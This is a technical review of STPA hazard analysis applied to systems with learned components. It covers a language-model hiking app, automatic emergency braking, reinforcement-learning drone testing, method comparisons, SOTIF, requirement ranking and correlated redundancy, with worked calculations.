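In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) assume that the learned model will sometimes be wrong and use STPA to decide what to build around it. A team can therefore prepare for the model's mistakes even if it can't explain them. The paper's example is an app that recommends hiking trails, in which a language model takes the user's request, fetches data from a trail database and writes an answer.

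The app had few safeguards beyond its written instructions and those built into ChatGPT, so there was hardly any control structure to analyse. Hong and colleagues therefore used STPA to design one. They listed hazards, devised controllers that might prevent each hazard or reduce its effects, and only then looked for unsafe control actions by those controllers. They counted human oversight and office procedures as controllers, as well as software.

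Using suggestions from the language model GPT-4o, the analysts listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50, then designed controllers for three of them: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data.

Hong and colleagues also listed the hazard that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, and they give it as an example of something they would not have anticipated without the analysis. Of the hazards listed, it is the most likely to kill somebody, but they didn't pursue it further. A controller for it could be simple, such as code that checks each trail against official closures and storm warnings before the user sees the answer. An analyst who had started from death and injury alone would probably have found this hazard with a much shorter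 list.

The second round of the analysis is more convincing. After designing the monitoring dashboard, Hong and colleagues asked how it could fail and realised that nobody had the job of looking at it. An operator who did look might stop after too many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alerts, and a person who checks in with the operator every month. They also recognised that a data scientist who changes the language model or its instructions might trust the new version too much and install it without checking how it works with the trail database.

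These flaws don't depend on how the language model chooses its words, so the analysis can find them even if the model is opaque. The same question would be useful for the AEB car, because recordings of hard braking by the driver will reveal missed pedestrians only if someone watches the recordings.

In their position paper, Hong and colleagues report no test of whether the redesigned app causes less harm. Their approach also leaves open how good the network in an AEB car has to be, which the designer cannot learn from a dashboard.

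### Requirements for learned perception

Several researchers have used STPA to derive requirements that a component team can train and test against. Patel and colleagues describe two approaches in their review of SOTIF research. Celik and colleagues link SOTIF requirements to properties of the learned component, such as its performance. These requirements address the triggering conditions that expose the component's limits. Kaneko and colleagues model the whole driving system around a deep neural network, combining STPA with CAST (causal analysis based on system theory), a companion method for investigating accidents.

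An invented example shows why it helps to start from the control loop. A common test for detectors compares the box the network draws around a pedestrian with the correct box, and counts the detection as correct if the overlap is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box around only the upper half of the pedestrian would pass.

Now suppose that the car has no radar and judges distance from the height of the box. The pedestrian seems twice as far away as they are. At 50 km/h, a brake controller that brakes fully when a collision is 1.5 seconds away should start at 20.8 metres. This one starts at 10.4 metres, and with braking at 8 m/s² the car hits the pedestrian at

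$$\sqrt{13.89^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 10.42} \approx 5.1 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 18 km/h. With the correct distance it would have stopped in time. The network found the pedestrian, so a count of misses would show nothing wrong. An STPA analyst is more likely to notice the problem, because the analyst asks how the controller's picture of the distance could be wrong. The resulting requirement might be that the height of the box is within 10% of the true height for every pedestrian within 40 metres.

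Such links between the vehicle and the network appear to be rare in the literature. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) surveys methods for deriving requirements for learned components and reports that little work does this systematically or keeps a traceable link to the requirements on the whole system.

Later that year, *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins, Burton and three others, 2025) gave an example using a network that detects lane markings so that a car can stay in the centre of its lane on a motorway. The team traces hazards of the whole system down to requirements on the network's behaviour and robustness. They call it the first detailed case study of its kind, which would mean that engineers had been putting learned perception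 into cars for years without a full published example to follow.

Patel and colleagues say STPA is difficult to use for this purpose because it takes expertise in modelling control structures, is complicated to align with the ISO standards, and depends on detailed data about functional insufficiencies. The dependence on data is awkward for a new network, because the team hopes to use the analysis to find those insufficiencies.

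### Testing a learned controller phase by phase

RL-STPA is for networks that choose the actions themselves. Senczyszyn and colleagues designed it for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns a *policy* for choosing actions. Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In this formula, a crash and a slow delivery differ only in how many points each one subtracts.

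Senczyszyn and colleagues begin with losses, hazards and constraints, as in ordinary STPA, but then divide the mission into phases because they can't diagram the inside of a learned controller. They still train the agent on the whole mission at once, but they test it on each phase separately and score only the behaviour that matters in that phase. They then disturb its sensors, actuators and surroundings to find the conditions in which it fails. They use these failures to limit where the agent may operate and to change its training, then repeat the cycle.

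Their case study is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It may fly at up to 15 m/s, has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. They split the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and then trained the agent on the whole mission for 20 million steps. They report results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a point on the other side. Flying too close costs points:

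$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

In this formula, $d_{\text{lidar}}$ is the measured distance to the tree and $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum distance. If the minimum is 0.25 metres, the penalty is 3 points for passing at 0.1 metres and 5 points for touching the tree.

The method specifies these ranges for the disturbances:

| What the test disturbs | Range |
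|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5; up to 50% of the field of view blocked; delays of up to 5 frames |
| Actuators | Responses up to 5 time steps late; random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind of up to 40 mph (about 18 m/s); fog from none to full density; moving obstacles |

The published results cover wind and the number of trees, with 20 flights in each condition:

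| Condition | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees close together, no wind | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the drone swerving too little near the three trees and either too little or too much in the wind. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its basic training, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 m/s. To prepare it for more general use, they added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They leave the results of this retraining to a later paper, so there is still no published evidence that the cycle makes a policy safer.

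The conclusion about safe conditions is too generous. The drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in the calmest condition tested, with a single tree and no wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues count those flights as successes because the drone didn't crash, but they were unsafe by the list of hazards from the first step, which includes violating the minimum separation. The worst case here might be a gust or a branch that the lidar didn't pick up.

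The limit of 4.5 m/s is also based on 19 successes in 20 flights. A drone that fails on average one flight in five would have about a 7% chance of doing at least that well.

It is also unclear how much the policy contributed to the failures in strong wind. If the 15 m/s limit applies to airspeed, no pilot or controller could make headway against an 18 m/s wind. Testing a conventional controller in the same wind would help separate weaknesses in the training from those in the aircraft. Without that comparison, the team might train the policy for millions of steps when the drone needs bigger motors instead. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have a limited understanding of the causes.

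### How much a set of tests can cover

The unsafe control actions in RL-STPA are as broad as those in ordinary STPA. One of them, the agent failing to avoid an obstacle as it approaches, covers any tree in any wind. But the loss scenarios come from test flights, and a flight past one tree in a steady wind covers little beyond those conditions.

The ranges above describe eight kinds of disturbance. Five levels of each give $5^8$, or 390,625, combinations, and flying each one 20 times would take almost eight million flights. The published results cover six conditions and 120 flights. None of them combines wind with a cluster of trees, although forests have both. Senczyszyn and colleagues sensibly propose concentrating the tests on critical regions, but to do that the team needs some idea of where those regions are.

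Even the full grid would omit some factors that matter. The disturbances don't include the package's weight, which affects how the drone handles and disappears at delivery. Random noise also poorly represents many real sensor errors. It averages out within a few readings, whereas a satellite signal that bounces off tree trunks can shift the drone's estimated position by metres for several seconds. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee, may miss rare cases, and depends on how realistic the simulation is.

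Once the failures have been fed back into training and the agent has trained at each tested wind speed, a good score at those speeds is weaker evidence of how it will handle gusts or a wind of 7 m/s. A team that uses RL-STPA should probably keep some disturbances out of training and use them only for testing.

Reasoning about control can find some problems before the first flight. If the lidar produces ten scans a second and one scan arrives a frame late, a drone flying at 15 m/s has moved 1.5 metres in the meantime, six times the distance it has to keep from trees. An analyst can conclude from this alone that the drone must either correct for its own movement or slow to 2.5 m/s near obstacles. Tests would reveal the problem only if somebody thought to combine a delayed sensor with fast flight close to a tree. Teams already follow the control loop when they choose to disturb sensors, actuators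 and surroundings, and they could take this much further by using each suspected flaw in the loop to choose the next test.

The AEB car's designers can do more of this reasoning because they can read the brake controller's code. If the controller starts partial braking whenever the radar reports an object less than two seconds away, they can show that it does so for any pedestrian the radar detects at that range, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. If a single network turned images and radar data into brake pressure, the designers would have to test the dark coat, the carnival costume and the mirror separately.

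## What STPA adds to other hazard analyses, and what it leaves out

A carmaker that already does an FMEA and the ISO 26262 hazard rating has to decide whether STPA is worth the extra work. Leveson and Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. In comparisons by other researchers, STPA analysts found some hazards that analysts using other methods missed, but also missed some that the others found. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, which someone needs to know before accepting the remaining risk.

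### STPA and FMEA on a collision avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system much like the AEB car's. A radar and a camera detect an obstacle, a controller estimates the probability of a collision and warns the driver, and the car brakes by itself if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had done the STPA for an earlier paper. Beer, who had about 20 years of industrial experience, did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results.

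The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. Matching the two lists leaves 30 distinct hazards:

| Found by | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | The engine keeps pushing because nothing reduces its torque |
| STPA only | 11 | A false signal makes the car brake without need |
| FMEA only | 8 | The switch from automatic to manual braking fails; an attacker imitates a sensor |

The paper's summary counts nine hazards found by STPA alone, but its matching table lists eleven. Both methods found mostly software errors and component failures, in similar proportions. The STPA went into more detail about causes, especially late or lost messages. The researchers estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time.

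The most telling difference is that the STPA listed three hazards in which a false signal makes the car brake needlessly, and the FMEA listed none. An FMEA can include such hazards, and Sulaman and colleagues use false brake activation as an example when they explain the method. But an STPA analyst has to ask, for every command, what happens if the controller gives it at the wrong moment, so this kind of hazard is hard to overlook. The STPA did not include the failed switch to manual braking, which shared the highest risk score in the FMEA. An analyst who treated the driver as a controller might well have found it.

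These counts depend heavily on how a hazard is defined. The FMEA list contains failure modes, while the STPA list contains mostly missing, wrong or late signals. Leveson and Thomas would call such signals unsafe control actions. By their definition of a hazard, a full STPA of the same car might have only two or three.

The study also can't show whether STPA helps with a learned detector, because both analysts treated object detection as an ordinary device that could break, send a wrong signal or contain a software defect. Neither asked which pedestrians a working detector would fail to recognise.

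### Students, container carriers and a mammography robot

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used fault trees, FMEA and STPA once each, on three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each technique and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

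| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of all correct answers that someone found. The three figures here add up to 100%, so they seem to be each technique's share of a single pool of requirements. They don't measure how many requirements all three groups missed, or how many of those in the pool would make a train safer. Each average also comes from only three group reports. Still, the students wrote 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA in 23% more time. They therefore wrote slightly more requirements per hour with STPA, although the paper rates it as less efficient because it took longer.

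In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team goes through a design and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to ask what would happen if the system deviated from it in each of these ways. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, compared HAZOP with STPA on driverless carriers that share a port's roads with lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, in about the same time. The two methods produced mostly similar scenarios, which isn't surprising because "late" is a guide word in HAZOP and part of a type of unsafe control action in STPA.

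Heikkilä and colleagues describe a difference between HAZOP and STPA that is important for learned components. HAZOP looks for departures from the design and assumes that the design itself is safe. STPA can also deal with a machine that works as designed and still causes an accident, which is the situation SOTIF was written for. But STPA requires participants to learn more theory, and Heikkilä and colleagues found that its long written entries sometimes got in the way of group work. They published no counts, so readers can't check how similar the scenarios from the two methods were.

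The most recent of these studies, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, April 2026), used two methods together to analyse a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. The team is developing the robot for patients who can't hold the position themselves and whom staff can't hold because of the radiation. They first applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, to each step of the procedure. They then used STPA only for unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient, leaving out the technical faults that SHARD had already covered.

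The team revised all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. It traced 13 of these 27 to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. One that came from both keeps the X-ray locked until the patient is stable and has agreed, the arms are still, and the radiographer has confirmed. The STPA-only requirements include showing clearly whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next step. The team had decided in advance which method would look at what, so these counts don't show that SHARD is the better method. That division seems sensible, because a patient who meets the robot once every three years won't behave like a trained operator, and the STPA gave the team a reason to list what patients might do, such as moving too early or not mentioning pain.

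### What the comparisons can show

With only one analyst per method, researchers can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Beer and Sulaman differed in experience as well as method, and two people using the same method would also have produced different lists. To measure the method's effect, researchers would need many analysts per method, preferably with similar training. The student experiment comes closest, but its participants had just learned all three techniques.

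A more basic problem is that nobody has the full list of hazards. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method*, in which two independent teams analysed an autonomous ship, speaks of "relative completeness", which is as much as any such study can measure. A method biologists use to count fish gives a rough idea of what both sides missed. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards there are, and it found 19 of the 30 distinct ones, the total would be

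$$\frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38,$$

so both analysts missed eight. The estimate assumes that they worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, obscure hazards are likely to escape everyone, so the true number is probably higher.

Many comparisons also come from people with a stake in the result. Sulaman and colleagues note that the earlier comparisons had been carried out by STPA's inventors or others involved in its development. In one of them, Fleming, Leveson and others analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and found 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the official safety documents. The result is useful, but the team could build on those documents and had a motive to keep looking. The choice of criteria can also affect the result. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*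 rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, partly on how well each deals with interactions between systems, which STPA was designed to do.

The handbook claims that STPA finds everything the other methods find, but the FMEA found eight hazards that the STPA missed. The STPA may have been done badly, but if every STPA that misses something counts as badly done, no comparison could refute the claim. Researchers can now avoid this problem by having each STPA audited against the new standard, SAE J3307, before anyone compares the results.

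The most convincing test would give analysts only the original design documents of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and check who finds the cause. The *STPA Handbook* mentions such tests in which only STPA succeeded. Heikkilä and colleagues note that the handbook gives no direct references for its claims of superiority, so readers can't tell how many of these tests there were or how many failed.

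### Fitting STPA into SOTIF

Berger recommends STPA as a supplement to HAZOP and other established analyses. ISO 21448 describes it in an annex, as guidance rather than a requirement, so a carmaker can comply with the standard without STPA or use it for several clauses. The control structure helps describe the system under clause 5, the unsafe control actions help find hazardous behaviours under clause 6, and the loss scenarios help find insufficiencies and triggers under clause 7. The resulting constraints help identify design changes for clause 8.

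Here is how one row of the AEB analysis translates:

| STPA term | Missed pedestrian | Nearest SOTIF term |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A pedestrian dies or suffers injuries | Harm |
| Hazard | The car does not keep a safe distance from a person in its path | Hazard, in a different sense |
| Unsafe control action | The brake controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the path and a collision is near | Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake |
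| Loss scenario | At dusk, the network misses a dark coat in front of a hedge, and the controller's process model shows a clear path | Triggering condition (dusk, coat and hedge) together with a functional insufficiency (the network often misses dark figures) |
| Constraint | The controller must start partial braking if the radar alone reports an object less than two seconds from collision | Design change |

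An unsafe control action by one controller does not always lead to a hazardous behaviour, which in SOTIF is a behaviour of the whole car. If the brake controller fails to act but a separate radar system stops the car, the failure is an unsafe control action, but the car has not behaved hazardously. SOTIF also treats the driver's failure to brake as lack of control, perhaps caused by foreseeable misuse, rather than as a hazardous behaviour. The development organisation might make the network less sensitive because drivers complain about needless braking. That decision may be the most useful thing the STPA finds, but SOTIF's causal chain has no obvious place for it.

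Loss scenarios also have to be sorted by the standard that covers them. A scenario caused by a dark coat belongs under ISO 21448, one caused by a broken sensor under ISO 26262, and one caused by a forged message under a security standard. STPA analysts don't separate these causes while they work, which is an advantage because a real accident can involve two of them. But somebody has to get each scenario to the right team afterwards.

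The word "hazard" is more confusing because STPA and SOTIF define it differently. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the car itself, such as braking sharply when its path is clear. In SOTIF, that braking is a hazardous behaviour, and the hazard is the danger it creates, such as being hit by the car behind. SOTIF then screens out hazards that people can generally control, which STPA never does because it assumes the worst case.

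A team that confuses the two meanings could therefore apply that screening to the STPA and delete the missed-pedestrian case before looking for its causes. Finishing the STPA before applying SOTIF's screening would be safer. The analysis would then include the driver who looks down at the next address, which would make it harder to claim that drivers generally brake in time.

### The missing probabilities

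Suppose the AEB team has found 40 loss scenarios and dealt with 30 of them. Its acceptance criterion allows one crash of this kind per 10 million kilometres. STPA doesn't estimate how often scenarios occur, so it can't help the team decide whether the other ten meet the criterion. One of them might happen every week somewhere in the fleet, while the other nine might never happen. This is the main objection to basing decisions about residual risk on STPA.

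Neither STPA nor HAZOP quantifies risk, and Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that both need to be used with a quantitative method. That method can be a fault tree if the team has failure data. The hazard rating in ISO 26262 at least gives an integrity level. *Application and comparison of STPA and functional safety analysis in ACC system* (Xia, Xi and colleagues, 2022) compares this rating with STPA on adaptive cruise control.

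Leveson sees the lack of probabilities in STPA as a strength. In the *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013), the goal of hazard analysis is to find the scenarios that lead to losses so that engineers can eliminate or control them, which doesn't require probabilities. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that probabilities for software and design errors have no sound basis. An engineer can test a thousand valves to see how often they wear out, but software doesn't wear out. If the requirements for the Mars Polar Lander omit the false signal from its legs, every copy of the software has the error from the first day. Analysts who insist on a number must either invent one or leave the software out, which makes the total look more precise than it is.

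This argument is persuasive for a missing requirement, because there is no population of similar carmakers from which to estimate how often one responds to complaints by making its detector less sensitive. It is much less persuasive for a trained network. A network's weaknesses are design errors too, but whether they cause harm depends on which scenes the car meets, and engineers can sample those scenes. They can record 100,000 approaches to pedestrians and count the dangerous runs of misses. The resulting estimate is based on observation, though it has the usual problems of rare events and changing roads.

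So the AEB team can measure how often the network misses dark figures, and use STPA for problems such as the wait for three images, which a frequency wouldn't help to fix. But it can't add the results up into a single probability of a crash. If one scenario has a measured rate of one in 20 million kilometres and another has no rate, the total is unknown, and the team should report it as unknown.

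### Ranking the results

Even engineers who agree with Leveson about probabilities have to decide what to fix first. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (Chen, El Badaoui et al., 2025) reports that an STPA of a complex system such as driverless traffic can produce a few thousand requirements.

Berger suggests borrowing FMEA's risk priority number, the product of three scores. Scoring occurrence requires the guesswork that Leveson wanted to avoid, and a serious problem can get a low product. In the FMEA by Sulaman and colleagues, an attacker who imitates a sensor had the highest possible severity but the lowest total, 15 out of 125, because Beer thought such an attack very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues call the number misleading in this case. Wrong output from the radar and camera scored only 18, though it should probably rank near the top for a car with a learned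 detector.

Chen and colleagues developed a more elaborate scheme for electric air taxis, which take off and land vertically, in a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. It first ranks the unsafe control actions from P1 to P5, using their severity, the influence of the controller and the opinions of experts. Experts then score each requirement on four factors:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{type} + 0.3 \times \text{regulatory gap} + 0.15 \times \text{time} + 0.15 \times \text{cost}$$

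Requirements that eliminate a cause score higher on "type" than those that rely on alarms or training. The regulatory gap is 1 if existing rules don't cover the requirement and 0 if they do. Requirements also score higher if they are quick and cheap to implement. A computer then varies the scores by up to 10% in, for example, 1,000 simulations and averages the resulting ranks, so the order depends less on any one judgement.

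Two requirements for the AEB car show what the formula rewards. Both address the same unsafe control action, so its priority doesn't separate them. The scores, from 0 to 1, are invented:

| Requirement | Type | Gap | Time | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial braking when only the radar reports an object | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A page in the driver's manual about poor detection at dusk | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

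The manual ranks first by a wide margin, although few drivers will read it and the braking would save lives. Varying the scores by 10% never changes the order. The simulation can show that a ranking is stable, but it adds no information about the car and can't correct a poor choice of weights.

Chen and colleagues call the formula's weight for the regulatory gap "likelihood", reasoning that a cause is likely to occur if no regulation covers it and unlikely if one does. This is a weak assumption, since speeding is both illegal and common. The factor makes more sense as a guide for a regulator, who needs to know where the rules have gaps, and the results contributed to a Civil Aviation Authority publication on the risks of air-taxi operations. A carmaker could use such a ranking to plan its work, but a low rank isn't evidence that a requirement concerns a small risk.

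### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in STPA is going through control actions one at a time and writing down what could go wrong. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Qi and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this. They used ChatGPT for an STPA of an emergency-braking system and of a system that manages electricity demand, and varied how the model and the human experts worked together.

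ChatGPT was too unreliable without human intervention, but a carefully designed collaboration could produce better results than human experts alone. Neither the complexity of the system description nor following common advice on writing prompts made a statistically significant difference. The analysis still depended on the analyst, whose job had shifted from writing entries to questioning and correcting them.

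The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones Qi and colleagues tested, so the finding about unreliability may no longer hold. A model's list of hazards is still hard to judge, because there is no correct list to check it against either. Longer lists don't solve this, as shown by Hong and colleagues' analysis of the hiking app, which listed more than a thousand hazards.

Language models could be more useful for comparing the methods. Researchers could have the same model do an FMEA and an STPA of the same car 50 times each, then see how much the lists vary and which hazards appear with only one method. No group of human experts would agree to that much repetition. This would largely remove the problem of having one analyst per method. But 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 independent analysts. If the model hasn't learned that sunglasses can defeat a driver-monitoring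 camera, it may omit that hazard all 50 times, whichever method it uses.

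## Measures that reduce the risk of a learned component

A carmaker can make a pedestrian detector safer by improving the network, limiting the conditions in which the car relies on it, or adding a check that catches its mistakes. Such checks are often much less effective in tests than in theory. A second detector tends to miss the same objects as the first, and a filter strict enough to remove nearly all false detections can also remove most of the real ones, which creates a new hazard for the team to analyse.

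### The order of preference

Safety engineers traditionally reduce risk in three steps, which ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out. They first try to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, then add protective devices against what remains, and only then tell users about the risk that is left. The builder of a packing machine might choose a motor too weak to crush a hand, then fit a guard, and finally put up a warning sign. The steps come in this order because the later ones depend on more things going right at the moment of danger. The sign works only if somebody reads and obeys it, while the motor can't crush a hand whatever anyone does.

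For the AEB car the steps might look like this:

| Step | Measures |
|---|---|
| Safer design | Better cameras, more training images taken at dusk, software limits on where and how fast the function operates |
| Protective measures | A second sensor that can trigger the brakes, a filter for uncertain detections, a monitor that watches the network, a simpler controller that takes over |
| Information for users | A dashboard message that pedestrian detection is limited in the dark, a page in the manual |

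This order ranks braking based on radar data alone above the page in the manual. The formula Chen and colleagues used to rank STPA requirements put the manual page first.

The same measure can belong to different steps depending on how the team implements it. A speed limit that the software enforces is part of the design, but one that appears only in the manual is information for users. Retraining fits the first step less well than it seems to. It makes misses rarer without ruling any out, so it has little in common with the weak motor. A radar rule in readable code is only a protective measure, yet engineers can show what it will do for every object the radar reports. For a learned component, the traditional order gives good reason not to rely on warnings, but it doesn't help much in choosing between the first two steps.

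### Limiting the operating domain

A team can turn the stopping-distance formula round to get a speed limit from the distance $d$ at which the network reliably finds pedestrians. With reaction time $t$ and braking rate $a$, the limit is

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

Suppose the network detects dark figures from 15 metres at night. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the speed limit is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. If the tracker needs another 0.3 seconds to confirm a detection, the limit drops to 37 km/h. In daylight, with a detection distance of 40 metres and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the limit would be 78 km/h. A single limit for all conditions would be too high at night or lower than necessary by day.

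How the team should apply the limit depends on who is driving. A driverless car can go slower in the dark. With AEB, a human chooses the speed, and switching the function off above 43 km/h would only remove the driver's backup. At 50 km/h, a car that detects the pedestrian from 15 metres still slows to 29 km/h before impact. The carmaker should therefore limit what it promises about missed pedestrians to speeds up to 43 km/h, but keep AEB active above that speed. Switching AEB off makes more sense as a measure against needless braking, where doing nothing is usually the safe response.

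Limits for newer driving models are harder to derive because there may be no detection distance to measure. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, studied Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips and repeated each run with disturbed images, including images with random noise at standard deviations of 10, 30, 50 and 70. They set the limit at the highest noise level that kept the average distance between the planned and recorded paths within 15% of its value on clean images.

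Over all clips the limit was 50. Six driving scenarios had at least 30 clips each, and in four of them the model stayed within the 15% margin even at 70, the highest level tested:

| Scenario | Clips | Error on clean images | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 |
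| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single overall limit wastes capacity in the four looser scenarios, but the difference is less certain than the table suggests. When they recalculated the overall limit on the classified clips alone, the model failed at noise level 70, where its average error was 2.214 metres, half a centimetre above the allowed 2.209. They also resampled the clips 10,000 times to test how stable the limits were. The limit of 70 held in 97.5% of resamples for right turns and 86.6% for passing, but in fewer than 60% for stop signals and intersections.

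The 15% margin also allows the most error in the scenarios that the model drives worst. A right turn passes with an average error of 3.5 metres, while lane keeping fails at 1.6 metres. A fixed margin in metres might well produce a different ranking.

The second finding is more useful for safety. Among runs in which the disturbance changed the model's written explanation, 11.8% of those at stop signals fell into the two most severe of six bands of path deviation, compared with 2.9% in lane keeping. Stop signals, the scenario with the looser noise limit, therefore had about four times the share of severe deviations. The study had no collision data, and the size of the deviation is only a proxy for harm. Still, a team that sets limits from average error alone could allow the most noise where failures are worst.

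A car can enforce a limit only if it can detect when it has reached it. A light sensor can measure darkness fairly well, but few cars have anything that measures image noise on the scale used in this experiment, so most could not enforce a limit on noise.

### Redundancy and shared errors

Suppose a car has two detection channels, each of which misses 1 in 1,000 objects, and it brakes if either finds something. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose 1% of objects are in fog, and each channel misses 10% of those and none of the others. Each channel still misses 1 in 1,000 objects overall, but in fog both miss the same object 1% of the time (10% of 10%), which is 1 in 10,000 of all objects. That is a hundred times the rate for independent misses, although neither channel influences the other.

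Engineers describe such a link with a correlation coefficient $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the channels always miss the same objects. For two channels that each miss a share $p$ of objects,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

In the fog example $\rho$ is about 0.1. With $p$ at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Correlation $\rho$ | Objects that both channels miss |
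|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

For more than two channels, engineers need a model of how many fail at once. The *binomial model* assumes that each of $n$ sensors fails independently with the same fixed probability $p$:

$$P(k \text{ failures}) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The *beta-binomial model* lets the probability itself vary from one situation to the next, as it does between clear air and fog. It draws the probability from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and then applies the binomial formula. Two parameters set the shape of the curve:

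$$\alpha = \frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

With $p$ at 1 in 1,000 and $\rho$ at 0.1, the drawn probability is close to zero in most situations and high in a few. Three sensors then all miss the same object about 18 times in a million, compared with once in a billion under the binomial model. Two sensors both miss it 101 times in a million, so adding the third reduces the misses by a factor of five or six, compared with a factor of a thousand if the sensors failed independently.

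Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, work through a stricter case. Three identical sensors each make one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours, and the system follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong $4.2 \times 10^{-19}$ times per hour. A correlation of only 0.00001 raises that rate about seven million times, to about $3 \times 10^{-12}$. (For correlations this small they switch to a related model, because the beta-binomial formula causes numerical problems.) The majority is still wrong less than one 30,000th as often as a single sensor, so redundancy helps, but a calculation that assumes independence can greatly understate the error rate.

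Measured correlations between neural networks are far larger. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to recognise small photographs of animals and machines. The correlation between a pair's errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using two different architectures barely changed it. Using separate training data reduced it more, but not below 0.57. The correlation fell further, but not far enough, when networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a crude imitation of different sensors. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

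The networks shared almost all their errors on the images they were most confident about. Some of these errors probably come from wrong labels in the test set, which redundancy can't fix. Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't apply them directly to real sensors. Their networks also misclassified between 9% and 34% of the images, and the correlation could be quite different for a detector that misses 1 in 1,000. Even so, given these results, anyone who claims that two networks fail independently has the burden of proving it.

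To get most of the benefit in the two-channel example, the team has to show that the channels are nearly independent, with $\rho$ no larger than about 0.001. By the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, this takes about 2.7 million labelled objects even if the true correlation is zero. That is almost as many as the roughly three million needed to test the pair directly for one joint miss in a million.

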